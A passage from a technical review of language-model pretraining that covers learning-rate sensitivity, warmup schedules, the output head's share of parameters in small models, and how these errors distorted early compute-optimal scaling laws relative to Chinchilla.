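At the largest size, the 0.5% penalty is 0.014 nats and the 3.1% penalty is 0.094 nats. A penalty of 0.014 nats is small enough to accept in exchange for skipping a 25-configuration search on a large model. The 0.094-nat penalty, which came from the setting with the least text, is about as much as some architecture changes gain. The true penalties could be higher than the table shows, since the search at each size may have missed the best settings.

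A small difference in loss did not always mean a small difference in ability. Jeha and colleagues tested the models on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. In English, the best 1.43-billion-parameter bilingual model with transferred settings answered 50.1% correctly, while the best one from the full search answered 57.7%. This gap was barely apparent from the Arabic loss. The full search could also choose a different mixture of languages along with its hyperparameters, and its best English model was trained on almost no Arabic.

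### A flat floor and a nearby wall

As a model grows, the curve of loss against learning rate can get flatter near its minimum while the learning rate above which training diverges gets lower. The findings are easier to reconcile if we treat these as separate effects.

The example below uses invented losses for two models at Wortsman and colleagues' seven learning rates. The large model's best loss is 2.7 nats, so a diverged run whose loss is capped at 10.4 has an excess loss of 7.7.

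| Learning rate | Excess loss, small model | Excess loss, large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0003 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 7.7 (diverged) |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 7.7 (diverged) |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.7 (diverged) |

The large model is easier to tune when judged by the share of good configurations, since four of the seven rates bring it within 0.1 nats of its best loss, compared with two for the small model. But its sensitivity score is 3.3 nats, almost nine times the small model's 0.38. If we leave out the diverged runs, the large model's score drops to 0.04, which makes it the less sensitive of the two.

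Lourie and colleagues' share counts a diverged run as one miss, the same as a run that ended slightly outside the threshold. Wortsman and colleagues' score can penalize it by almost 8 nats. Both choices are reasonable. The share is useful for someone running many cheap experiments, who can discard the failures, while the score better reflects the concerns of someone who can afford only one large run.

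Failed runs probably account for much of Srivastava and Kanan's scores too. They counted a run as failed if its loss was more than 1 nat above the best. If each learning rate they tested on the 1.3-billion-parameter Pre-Norm model was double the previous one, as at the smaller sizes, then four of the seven runs failed, and those four account for at least about half of the model's score of 1.16.

The learning rate above which training diverges also isn't a sharp threshold. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters four times on the same noisy mixture, changing only the seed, and two of the runs diverged. One successful run near the threshold doesn't guarantee that the next will succeed. Halving the best learning rate hurts the result only slightly, but doubling it can ruin the run.

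Divergence at high learning rates doesn't fully explain why larger models can be more sensitive. With QK-layernorm, Wortsman and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter model trained at the highest learning rate without diverging, yet sensitivity still rose with size. The most likely reason is that the smallest models trained on far more tokens per parameter, which made their loss unusually flat around the best learning rate.

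### What the falling trend depends on

The evidence that larger models are easier to tune is strongest when the amount of fresh text grows in proportion to the model. Keeping the amount of text fixed makes small models look easy to tune, as in Wortsman and colleagues' runs. Repeating a small amount of text makes large models overfit, as in Jeha and colleagues' Arabic runs, and their weight decay then needs careful tuning.

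Larger models' lower sensitivity to hyperparameters also depends on an architecture and schedule that keep the best learning rate well below the rate at which training becomes unstable. Normalization inside each block, normalized queries and keys, and a long enough warmup all help. Great depth hurts, and Lourie and colleagues' main search went no deeper than 16 layers. They found that the share of good configurations rose only slightly with model size when normalization came after each block. This is consistent with the very low learning rates that Srivastava and Kanan's Post-Norm models needed.

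The share of good hyperparameter configurations may not keep growing with model size. Lourie and colleagues sampled learning rates evenly on a log scale from 0.00001 to 0.1. If training diverges above 0.016, the limit for Srivastava and Kanan's 58-million-parameter Pre-Norm model, about 80% of those samples are usable. If it diverges above 0.0005, the limit at 1.3 billion parameters, only about 42% are, so the share of good configurations could not exceed 42%, however little the loss varied among the usable learning rates. The share had reached 28% at 134 million parameters. If the divergence limit keeps falling as models grow, the share could peak and start to fall at sizes that the random search did not cover.

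## Why a fixed warmup hurts small models most

Large models often need a long warmup to train stably at a high learning rate. The same warmup can last longer than a small model's entire training run.

### Why early updates are too large

Warmup keeps the first updates small. In *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for 5,000 updates, about 20 tokens per parameter, with warmups of 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the run. Even the shortest warmup gave a clearly lower final loss than none. The run without warmup improved faster at first but then fell behind, and training slightly longer did not close the gap because the large early updates had done lasting damage.

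Adam causes part of the problem. It moves each weight according to a running average of recent gradients, in which gradients from different batches partly cancel. At the first update, the average contains only one gradient, so nothing cancels, and Adam also scales up the early averages because they start from zero. If gradients point in unrelated directions, update number t is too large by a factor of

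√((1 + β₁ᵗ)/(1 − β₁ᵗ))

With the usual β₁ of 0.9, the first update is 4.4 times too large and the tenth is 1.4 times too large.

Early updates are also large compared with the initial weights, so they quickly change the weights' direction. Early gradients from different texts point in much the same direction, so their effects add up and the network's internal vectors change too fast.

To test these explanations, Kosson and colleagues modified Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of the averaged gradient. Warmup still helped when they fixed the size of every update, but it helped less when they fixed the size relative to the weights. When they also averaged gradients over more steps and shrank the earliest updates, training without warmup worked best. They still recommend a short warmup, because they tested these changes in only a few settings.

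Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, explain warmup by how the loss's curvature limits the learning rate. Under Adam, the relevant curvature starts very high and falls early in training, so starting at the full learning rate exceeds the limit and the loss spikes. Adam's running average of gradient sizes then stays inflated, which makes later updates too small. Warmup gives the curvature time to fall, so training can use a higher peak rate. At a fixed peak rate, lengthening the warmup helped only marginally. These experiments used small image classifiers and small language models.

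Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, tie the curvature to the loss itself. They assume that

curvature ≤ H₀ + H₁ × (loss − lowest possible loss)

where H₀ and H₁ are constants. The safe step size is roughly the inverse of the curvature, so it grows as the loss falls, which produces a warmup. For losses that obey this bound and meet a further condition on their shape, they prove that gradient descent with this growing step needs fewer updates than with a fixed step when the starting loss is high. The proof covers plain gradient descent, and they leave Adam and Muon to later work.

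They checked the bound by training models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters in very small steps. For much of early training, the estimated curvature fell roughly linearly with the loss. In the 70-million-parameter model, this phase covered about 20% of the total fall in loss. It ended at the same loss regardless of the learning rate, and the curvature then rose.

They also tried a schedule that multiplies the peak learning rate by C/loss whenever the loss is above a constant C. With C = 4 and a starting loss of 10.8, training begins at 37% of the peak rate and reaches the peak when the loss falls to 4. This schedule performed about as well as a tuned linear warmup at all three sizes, and both beat no warmup. Among linear warmups of 0%, 10% and 20% of the run, 10% to 20% worked best.

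### When the warmup outlasts the run

Kaplan and colleagues warmed up for 3,000 updates at every model size. At 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the warmup used 1.57 billion tokens. That was only 1.2% of their full runs of 250,000 updates, but the most efficient run for a small model is much shorter. The table applies the same warmup and batch size to runs of 20 tokens per parameter. Its last column assumes that the learning rate stays at its peak after warmup.

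| Parameters | Tokens in the run | Updates | Warmup as a share of the run | Average learning rate as a share of the peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.2 million | 103 million | 197 | 1,520% | 3% |
| 22 million | 450 million | 858 | 350% | 14% |
| 79 million | 1.57 billion | 3,000 | 100% | 50% |
| 108 million | 2.17 billion | 4,139 | 72% | 64% |
| 902 million | 18 billion | 34,397 | 9% | 96% |

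The smallest model stops training when its learning rate has reached only 6.6% of the peak. A sweep of peak learning rates could partly hide the problem, since a peak 15 times too high would bring the final rate up to a sensible value. The "best" learning rate from the sweep would then be far too high for a run with a shorter warmup.

A smaller batch alone would not solve the problem, because even the small batches that Porian and colleagues chose for this model give it only about 2,500 updates, fewer than the 3,000 in the warmup.

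Porian and colleagues measured the effect of this warmup by copying it and then shortening it. The shorter warmup lowered the best attainable loss by up to 0.5 nats per token with small compute budgets, but made little difference with large ones. On their smallest budget, 1.25 × 10¹⁶ operations, even their smallest model could process only about 400 million tokens, a quarter of the old warmup, so none of their models could have finished warming up. The long warmup also helped distort the first scaling law.

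### One token of warmup per parameter

Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warmup with one warmup token per parameter. In a run of 20 tokens per parameter, the warmup is then 5% of the run at every model size. In runs with cosine decay, they also capped the warmup at 20% of the run, which shortens it only when there are fewer than five training tokens per parameter.

They checked the rule on a model with 108 million parameters, trained on about 2.1 billion tokens.

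| Warmup tokens per parameter | Share of the run | Loss (nats) | Above the best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1.3% | 3.546 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 3.542 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 5% | 3.532 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 10% | 3.528 | 0 |
| 4 | 21% | 3.536 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 41% | 3.543 | 0.015 |
| 16 | 83% | 3.586 | 0.058 |

Each loss has an error of about 0.002 nats because the validation text is limited, so the difference in loss between warmups of one and two tokens per parameter is barely meaningful. Any warmup from 1.3% to 41% of the run raised the loss by less than 0.02 nats. The loss rose sharply only when warmup took up most of the run. For this model, the fixed warmup of 1.57 billion tokens would be 14.5 tokens per parameter, close to the last row. It would therefore raise the loss by roughly 0.05 nats, about a tenth of the largest penalty at small budgets.

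This experiment supports the rule at one model size and one length of training. One token per parameter is also 5% of this run, so the experiment cannot show whether the warmup should grow with the model or with the run. If a small model trains for 1,000 tokens per parameter, a warmup of one token per parameter is only 0.1% of the run, not 5%.

### Warmup as a percentage of the run

Many developers now set the warmup as a percentage of the updates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1% to 5% as typical for pretraining. A warmup set this way cannot outlast the run, but on a very short run it may be too short to work. The shortest runs in the random search by Lourie and colleagues had 32 updates, so even the longest warmup they allowed (12.5%) lasted only four. By the calculation above, Adam's updates can still be 1.4 times too large at the tenth update.

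On long runs, the best warmup percentage depends on the learning rate. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) trained models with about 60, 100 and 350 million parameters for 128,000 updates, or 16.8 billion tokens. It tested warmups from zero to 64,000 updates and kept the learning rate constant afterwards. At low peak rates, little or no warmup was best, however long the run. At high peak rates, the best warmup grew with the length of the run. The best run at each size had a peak rate of 0.004 or 0.005 and a warmup of 30,000 to 50,000 updates, or 23% to 39% of the run. A warmup of one token per parameter would have lasted only about 300 to 2,600 updates.

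They explain this with a bowl-shaped loss that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. As in the earlier bowl example, each update multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ and the excess loss by the square of that. If ηλ is 1.95 at the peak rate, each update removes only about 10% of the excess loss. At half the peak rate, ηλ is 0.975 and each update removes 99.9%. Warmup passes through these lower rates and removes errors that would otherwise persist.

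In the shallow directions, warmup only slows progress. A linear warmup of W updates sets progress back by about W/2 updates at the peak rate. This delay matters less in a longer run, so a longer warmup becomes worthwhile.

The usual warmup rules raised the loss only slightly in these experiments. Averaged over model sizes, peak learning rates and run lengths of 50,000 to 128,000 updates, a warmup of 1,000 updates gave a loss 0.014 nats higher than the best warmup tested, and a warmup lasting 10% of the run gave a loss 0.013 nats higher. Topollai and Choromanska then trained the 100-million-parameter model for 1 million updates with a smaller batch, and compared both rules with a warmup length predicted from three short runs at each peak rate.

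| Peak learning rate | Loss, 1,000-update warmup | Loss, 10% warmup | Loss, predicted warmup | Predicted warmup (updates) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0005 | 3.311 | 3.339 | 3.311 | 800 |
| 0.002 | 3.402 | 3.340 | 3.338 | 126,000 |
| 0.005 | 3.322 | 3.314 | 3.303 | 451,000 |

Neither rule was better at every peak rate. The 10% warmup was 0.028 nats worse at the lowest rate, and the 1,000-update warmup was 0.064 nats worse at the middle one. The second gap may be exaggerated, because the 1,000-update warmup did much better at both the lower and the higher rate. But a developer who used only 1,000-update warmups would have picked the lowest rate and been only 0.008 nats above the best result in the table. Long warmups mostly make high learning rates usable, which agrees with Kalra and Barkeshli, and the gain over a well-chosen lower rate can be small.

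Longer warmup does not fix every instability either. *Peri-LN* (2025) compared Pre-Norm with Peri-Norm and found that their ranking across learning rates stayed the same when warmup rose from 10% to 30% of the run. The longer warmup also did not reduce the number of sudden jumps in gradient size in Pre-Norm models.

### Are larger models less sensitive to warmup length?

The penalty for a fixed warmup shrinks with scale because the same number of tokens takes up a smaller share of a longer run. This does not show that larger models are less sensitive to warmup when it takes up the same share of their runs. Porian and colleagues showed that shortening the warmup helped much less at larger budgets, but the old warmup was also a much smaller part of those runs. The random search varied warmup at every model size, but it varied six other settings at the same time, so the spread of losses does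 not isolate the effect of warmup.

The direct evidence on larger models is mixed, and none of it goes beyond about 410 million parameters. In experiments by Topollai and Choromanska, the best warmup was 23% of the run at 60 million parameters, 39% at 100 million and 31% at 350 million, with no steady trend. But the shortest warmup that prevented training from failing grew with model size. Alimisis and colleagues found a hint of the opposite in the early phase of falling curvature, which lasted for fewer updates under Adam than under plain gradient descent, especially in larger models. They suggest that Adam may therefore need a shorter warmup.

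Repeating the 108-million-parameter experiment at 5 million and 900 million parameters would help settle whether larger models tolerate a fixed warmup only because their runs are longer. Each model would need the same number of tokens per parameter, the same warmup percentages and its own best peak learning rate. If both sizes had the same extra loss at each warmup percentage, longer runs would be the only reason.

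## How the output head dominates small models

Porian and colleagues set warmup to one token per parameter, including the weights in the output head. The head holds nearly all the weights in their smallest model. Leaving it out of the parameter count makes small models appear to need much less compute than they do. Its size may also affect which hyperparameters suit a small model, but the evidence for that is weaker.

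### How the head's share shrinks with size

The head has V × d weights, where V is the vocabulary size and d the width. The rest of the network, the body, has about 12 × l × d² weights in Porian and colleagues' design, where l is the number of layers. Doubling the width therefore doubles the head and quadruples the body. Developers usually add layers as they add width, so in practice the body grows about eightfold.

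The smallest model has 4.84 million weights in its head and 0.33 million in its body. The largest has 1,504 × 50,432 = 75.8 million in its head and 826 million in its body, so its head is 16 times larger and its body about 2,500 times larger. The table gives six of the 16 sizes that Porian and colleagues trained, and its weight counts exclude the input embedding.

| Width | Layers | All weights (millions) | Head (millions) | Head's share |
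| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 96 | 3 | 5.17 | 4.84 | 94% |
| 224 | 6 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 72% |
| 384 | 10 | 37.1 | 19.4 | 52% |
| 480 | 12 | 57.4 | 24.2 | 42% |
| 1,024 | 23 | 347 | 51.6 | 15% |
| 1,504 | 30 | 902 | 75.8 | 8% |

The head holds half the weights when 12 × l × d equals V. With this vocabulary, that happens at about 41 million parameters.

If the width stays about 40 times the number of layers, the model size at the halfway point grows as the vocabulary size V to the power 1.5, from about 21 million parameters for a vocabulary of 32,000 to 173 million for one of 131,072. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, derived nearly the same figure for 32,000 tokens from the model sizes in the 2022 Chinchilla scaling-law study.

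The output head also dominates the small models in the random search by Lourie and colleagues. Calculated from the models' widths and their vocabulary of 50,536, the head's share of the effective parameters is 93% in the smallest model and 19% in the largest. At the four sizes they used to fit scaling laws, from 4 to 34 million parameters, the share is at least 60%.

### Leaving out the head makes small models look cheap

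Unlike the input embedding, the head needs a full matrix multiplication at every position, so each of its weights takes as much compute as a weight in the body. Kaplan and colleagues left out both the embedding and the head when they estimated compute. Porian and colleagues suggest that this was because the models had tied weights, meaning that one matrix served as both. Excluding the embedding from the count then also excluded the head, even though the head's multiplications still had to be computed.

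If the estimate leaves out the head, the 5-million-parameter model appears to need one-sixteenth of the compute it uses. For the 902-million-parameter model, the estimate is only 8% too low. An error of about the same percentage at every size would do little harm, because it would shift all the models about equally. For example, leaving out attention's arithmetic understates compute by 9% to 17% across all 16 sizes, and Porian and colleagues got similar results with and without it.

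The best model size grows as compute raised to a power, called the compute-optimal exponent. Not counting the output head distorts this exponent. When it is 0.5, model size and the amount of training text grow at the same rate. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the first scaling law on web text without counting the head, they got an exponent of 0.84. Counting the head lowered it to 0.71, and changing the warmup and optimizer settings lowered it the rest of the way to 0.5.

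If the compute estimate leaves out the output head, the best model size seems to rise too steeply with compute, so the exponent is too high. Suppose depth increases in proportion to width. Making the 5-million-parameter model 1% larger then means making its body 2.7% larger, because the head grows more slowly than the body. An estimate that covers only the body therefore shows a 2.7% increase in compute per token. This makes larger models look inefficient at small compute budgets, and the apparent best choice is a tiny model trained on a great deal of text. For the 902-million-parameter model, 1% more parameters seems to require only 1.1% more compute per token, so the bias nearly disappears. In the reproduction, the apparent best number of tokens per parameter ranged from 8 to 1,536 without the head, and from 9 to 232 with it.

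Pearce and Song reached the same conclusion by rewriting the 2022 scaling law in terms of the body alone and calculating the exponent a researcher would then measure. With one set of fitted constants, their formula gives an exponent of 0.76 for extremely small models, 0.85 at the halfway point and 0.51 for very large ones. No single power law fits the whole range, but one fitted to the sizes Kaplan and colleagues used gives 0.74 to 0.78.

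They also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when counting all parameters and 0.74 when counting only the body. These models are extreme, since with a vocabulary of 50,257 the smallest could be only about 16 wide. But both analyses used the same training runs, so only the way parameters were counted can explain the difference.

### Why six parameter counts all predict the loss

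Lourie and colleagues seem to disagree. They fitted the scaling law for loss using six definitions of model size, with or without attention and with the vocabulary matrices counted zero, one or two times. Each definition gave a reasonable law, and they concluded that the choice of definition makes only a small difference.

Lourie and colleagues asked how well a formula predicts loss from model size and the amount of training text, while Porian and colleagues asked how to divide a compute budget between the two. If model size is counted differently, the formula's constants can change to compensate, but those constants also determine how the budget should be divided.

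Suppose that, with the head counted, the part of the loss due to limited model size falls as the parameter count to the power −0.34, the exponent in the 2022 law. Across Lourie and colleagues' four smallest models, the count grows 9.3-fold with the head and 56-fold without it, because almost all of the smallest model's parameters are in the head. Without the head, an exponent of −0.19 then gives the same total fall in loss. At the two sizes in between, the two curves differ by at most about 0.1 nats per token, or 0.03 bits per character. At 268 million parameters, the curve without the head would predict a loss about 0.12 nats too high, though a fit that could also adjust the other constants would probably come closer.

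For a law of this form, the best model size grows as compute to the power n/(m + n), where m is the exponent for parameters and n the exponent for text. With n at 0.28, this power is 0.45 when m is 0.34 and 0.60 when m is 0.19. Two formulas that predict nearly the same losses therefore imply quite different ways to divide compute between model size and text. The value of 0.60 is correct only if the head's arithmetic takes no compute.

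A researcher could still use the body-only count safely by measuring each model's compute separately, instead of multiplying the count by the number of tokens. Lourie and colleagues avoid the problem by using effective parameters, which they chose because multiplying six by the effective parameters and the number of tokens gives the compute exactly.

Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters instead. That works well for tied weights, where the embedding and head share one matrix. With separate matrices, it overstates the compute that small models use. The 5-million-parameter model would count as 10 million because its embedding is as large as its head, even though the embedding requires almost no arithmetic.

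### What a narrow head does to training

A model with a width of 96 is mostly a softmax classifier, a single layer that sorts vectors of 96 numbers into 50,432 classes. A sweep on such a model may therefore find settings that suit the classifier but not a large model, where most of the weights are in the body. This is a conjecture. Researchers have measured several related effects, but no one has measured how much of small models' sensitivity comes from the head.

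The best evidence concerns learning speed. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained eight models on 11 billion tokens each. The models had the same six-layer body, 4,096 wide, but differed in the width of a layer just before the head, which ranged from 32 to 4,096. The full-width model reached the narrowest model's final loss after only 700 million tokens, about 16 times sooner. The average score on six multiple-choice tests rose from 42.0 at width 32 to 49.1 at width 256, but only to 50.8 at 4,096.

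*Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) had earlier found a similar threshold by freezing the bodies of trained models and fitting new heads of limited width to their output vectors. Performance started to drop when the width fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. All but the largest of Lourie and colleagues' models are narrower than that.

Godey and Artzi attribute the slower learning to a limit on what the body can learn from its errors. At each position, the gradient gives a desired change for every score in the vocabulary. The body can change the scores only by moving its output vector, so it can produce only the combinations of changes that the head allows. In five families of published models, 95% to 99% of the gradient's length lay outside those combinations, and this share was smaller in wider models. The body can therefore make only a small part of the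 change that would lower the loss fastest. Training doesn't discard 95% of the useful information, though, because the head's own weights still receive the full signal and the body's gradient is still exact.

To measure sensitivity directly, they trained a model with a width of 576 and a 106-million-parameter body on 41 million tokens of an invented language in which every sequence repeats a single token. With small vocabularies, most learning rates worked. As the vocabulary grew towards 131,072 tokens, high learning rates began to fail, and eventually no rate in the tested range worked well. Combining a narrow vector with a large vocabulary, as tiny language models do, can therefore make the learning rate harder to choose.

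But a larger vocabulary also left less text for each token. With 640,000 sequences, each token filled about 625 at the smallest vocabulary and about five at the largest. Some of the added sensitivity could come from this scarcity. The language is also far simpler than real text.

### Whether the head needs its own settings

If the head and the body needed very different learning rates, a tiny model's best single rate would probably be wrong for a large model. In *Optimal Embedding Learning Rate in LLMs*, Hayou and Liu (2025) looked for such a difference by separately varying the learning rates and initial weights of the embedding, the hidden layers and the head, at widths from 256 to 4,096 and with a vocabulary of 32,768. The hidden layers and the head generally did best with the same learning rate and initial weight size. Only the embedding's best rate followed a different trend. This counts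 against the conjecture, although the models were wider than the smallest ones in scaling studies and were trained on WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles.

Results from changing the optimizer point the other way. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) trained a model of about 1 billion parameters with AdamW, then replaced AdamW for the head alone. The loss fell by 0.029 nats with one replacement and 0.035 with another, without retuning the learning rates. Using the second replacement for the embedding alone raised the loss by 0.057 nats. So the best optimizer for one vocabulary matrix can harm the other, even in a model where the head no longer dominates. Mlodozeniec and colleagues gained more from separate settings at 50 million parameters than at 7.2 billion, which also fits the idea that small models need more careful treatment of individual parts. However,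 their search changed many parts at once, so it does not isolate the head's effect.

Weight tying uses one matrix as both the embedding and the output head. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that when the two matrices are separate, the head changes much faster than the embedding early in training. A tied matrix ends up more like a separate head than a separate embedding. The paper suggests that the head's large early updates may shape the shared matrix in ways that hurt the first layers, but it does not measure how much. In Godey and Artzi's invented language, tying made no strong difference to the learning-rate results.

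μP has its own settings for the head. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), which extended μP to Adam, describes a multiplier on the head's output that developers can tune on a small model. In tests on small Transformers, its best value stayed about the same as width increased.

μP's smaller initial weights for the head probably matter little in practice. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and a standard parametrization with width-scaled learning rates. Nearly all of μP's advantage came from its higher learning rate for the embedding. Larger initial weights in the head make the loss more sharply curved at the start of training, but warmup largely offsets this.

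A deeper problem is that the theory behind μP holds the vocabulary size fixed while the width grows without limit. Hayou and Liu point out that in real language models the vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. The smallest models are the furthest from the theory's assumptions. Porian and colleagues' smallest model has 525 vocabulary tokens per unit of width, compared with 34 in their largest.

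In the random search, good configurations became more common as models grew, but the head's share of effective parameters also fell from 93% to 19%. The search therefore cannot separate the effect of the head from other effects of size. Repeating it with a 4,096-token vocabulary would help, because the head would account for about 53% of the smallest model's effective parameters instead of 93%. If small models then tolerated poor settings much better, the head would be a large part of the explanation. A smaller vocabulary also splits the same text into more tokens, so the comparison would have to use bits per character and give each model the same number of updates.

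## How small-model settings distorted the first scaling laws

Between 2020 and 2022, the developers of the largest language models followed advice that came mostly from small models with unsuitable settings. The advice was to use nearly all extra compute for a larger model and very little for training on more text. A 2022 study contradicted it, and in 2024 researchers traced the error to an unsuitable warmup, untuned hyperparameters and a compute count that left out the output head.

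### Two exponents

In both studies, the best model size grows as Cᵃ, where C is compute and a is the compute-optimal exponent, so the best number of tokens grows as C¹⁻ᵃ. If compute grows tenfold and a is 0.5, the model size and the number of tokens should each grow 3.2-fold. If a is 0.88, the model size should grow 7.6-fold and the number of tokens only 1.3-fold.

Kaplan and colleagues give two values of the exponent a. A fit to their runs as trained gives 0.88, and a version adjusted for batch size gives 0.73, the figure they put in the text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the exponent in three ways. Taking the lowest loss that any training curve reached at each level of compute gave 0.50. Varying the model size at fixed compute and finding the size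 with the lowest loss gave 0.49. Fitting the scaling-law formula to all the final losses gave 0.46.

The first law gives a model size of 1.6 × 10⁹ × (C / (8.64 × 10¹⁹))^0.88 parameters, where C is the training compute in FLOPs. The table compares it with the later rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

| Compute (operations) | Best size, first law | Best size, 20 tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
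| 1.25 × 10¹⁶ | 0.7 million | 10 million |
| 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 370 million | 370 million |
| 5.88 × 10²³ | 3.8 trillion | 70 billion |

The last row is for the compute used to train Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind built to test their law. For that compute, the first law gives a model 54 times as large as Chinchilla, trained on only 26 billion tokens, or one token for every 145 parameters. Even with the adjusted exponent of 0.73, the law gives about 820 billion parameters.

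The two laws agree at a few hundred million parameters, so a check at that size would not have exposed the error. For a training budget of 10²¹ operations, Hoffmann and colleagues calculated a best size of 4.68 billion parameters from the first law and 2.86 billion from their own. They trained a model near each size, and the smaller one reached a lower loss.

### The models built under the first law

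According to Porian and colleagues, the first scaling law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, including Gopher, Jurassic-1 and MT-NLG. The figures below come from Hoffmann and colleagues, except for the last column, which is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
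| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

None of these developers built models as large as the formula implied. GPT-3 took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations to train, and even the adjusted law gives roughly 520 billion parameters for that much compute, three times GPT-3's size. Developers mostly followed the first law's direction, making models larger while keeping the training text near 300 billion tokens.

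Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Some of that gain came from a better optimizer setup rather than the new split between size and text. The new setup clearly beat Gopher's when Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two on a 680-million-parameter model.

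### What the first team noticed

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their batch of 524,288 tokens was too large for some runs. They used the critical batch size, above which a larger batch starts to waste compute, and found that it depended on the loss a model had reached:

critical batch ≈ 2 × 10⁸ / loss^4.8 tokens

Their correction estimates the compute a run would have needed with a much smaller batch, by dividing the actual compute by 1 + (batch / critical batch). At a loss of 4.5 nats, the critical batch is about 155,000 tokens, so the run would have needed only 23% of the compute it used. At a loss of 3 nats, the critical batch is about 1.07 million tokens, and the run would have needed 67%. The correction therefore reduces compute by a larger fraction for small, high-loss runs than for large ones. This spreads the same range of model sizes over a wider range of compute, which lowers the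 exponent from 0.88 to 0.73.

They did not correct the other two problems. They trained nearly every model with the same 3,000-update warmup, as part of a schedule designed for runs that approach convergence. To justify the schedule, they compared several alternatives on a 3-million-parameter model and found little difference, provided that the sum of the learning rates over the run was large enough and the schedule included a warmup and a final decay. A run that ends during its warmup does not meet these conditions.

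Their caveats also come close to the eventual diagnosis. They warned that they might have failed to tune an important hyperparameter, and said they had not tried higher learning rates on runs that stopped short of convergence. The compute-optimal law depends on those short runs, because under that law training should stop well before convergence.

### Rerunning the first law

Porian and colleagues set out to reproduce the 2020 result and then remove its suspected errors one at a time. They used over 900 training runs and 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. For each of 12 compute budgets, doubling from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations, they plotted the loss against model size and interpolated to find the lowest point. They repeated this many times with random noise added to the losses, to see how far the lowest point moved, and then fitted a power law to the best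 sizes.

The reproduction's models follow the newer Llama design and have a context length of 2,048 tokens instead of the original 1,024. The batch size in tokens, the warmup and the length of the learning-rate decay match the original, and every model has the same peak learning rate of 0.003.

The table shows the exponent after each change, measured on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web pages, and on OpenWebText2, a smaller collection that resembles the original training text. The last two columns are for RefinedWeb. The final row replaces the learning-rate decay in the row above with a constant rate after warmup.

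| Settings | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best size at Chinchilla's compute | Best tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduction of the 2020 study | 0.835 | 0.864 | 3 trillion | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output head counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 787 billion | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 292 billion | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 183 billion | 10 to 39 |
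| Learning rate, batch size and β₂ tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 77 billion | 14 to 16 |

On RefinedWeb, the exponent drops by 0.338 in total. Counting the head accounts for 0.129 of this, the shorter warmup for 0.104, and tuning for 0.105. A further experiment suggests that the order of the corrections has little effect on these shares. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuned settings but restored the long warmup and the uncounted head, the exponent was 0.717, so tuning lowers it by 0.118 when it comes first and by 0.105 when it comes last. The 0.717 is also close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues got by adjusting for batch size alone.

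### Why each correction lowers the exponent

A mistake changes the exponent only if it shifts the apparent best model size by a larger factor at some budgets than at others. Raising every loss by the same amount would not shift it at all. All three of these mistakes made small models trained on a lot of text look best at small budgets.

The uncounted head did this through the accounting, by making tiny models look far cheaper than they are.

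The long warmup lasted for 1.57 billion tokens. At small budgets, a reasonably sized model would run out of compute before the warmup ended, so a smaller model that could process more text reached the lowest loss. Once the budget was large enough to get past the warmup, the best amount of text hardly grew, and nearly all the additional compute went into model size. If the amount of text did not grow at all, the exponent relating the best model size to compute would be exactly 1. With the shorter warmup, the best run at every budget trained on at least five times as many tokens as its warmup used.

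The fixed batch size had a similar effect. At the smallest budget, a 10-million-parameter model can train on about 200 million tokens, or fewer than 400 updates of 524,288 tokens each. A smaller model gets more text for the same budget and so more updates, which gives it an advantage unrelated to its size. After tuning, the smallest models used higher learning rates and batches less than a tenth as large, and the advantage disappeared.

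Compute grew 2,048-fold over the 12 budgets. According to the fitted exponents, the best amount of training text grew only 3.5-fold in the reproduction, but 46-fold after all the corrections, about as fast as model size.

### Half a nat at the small end

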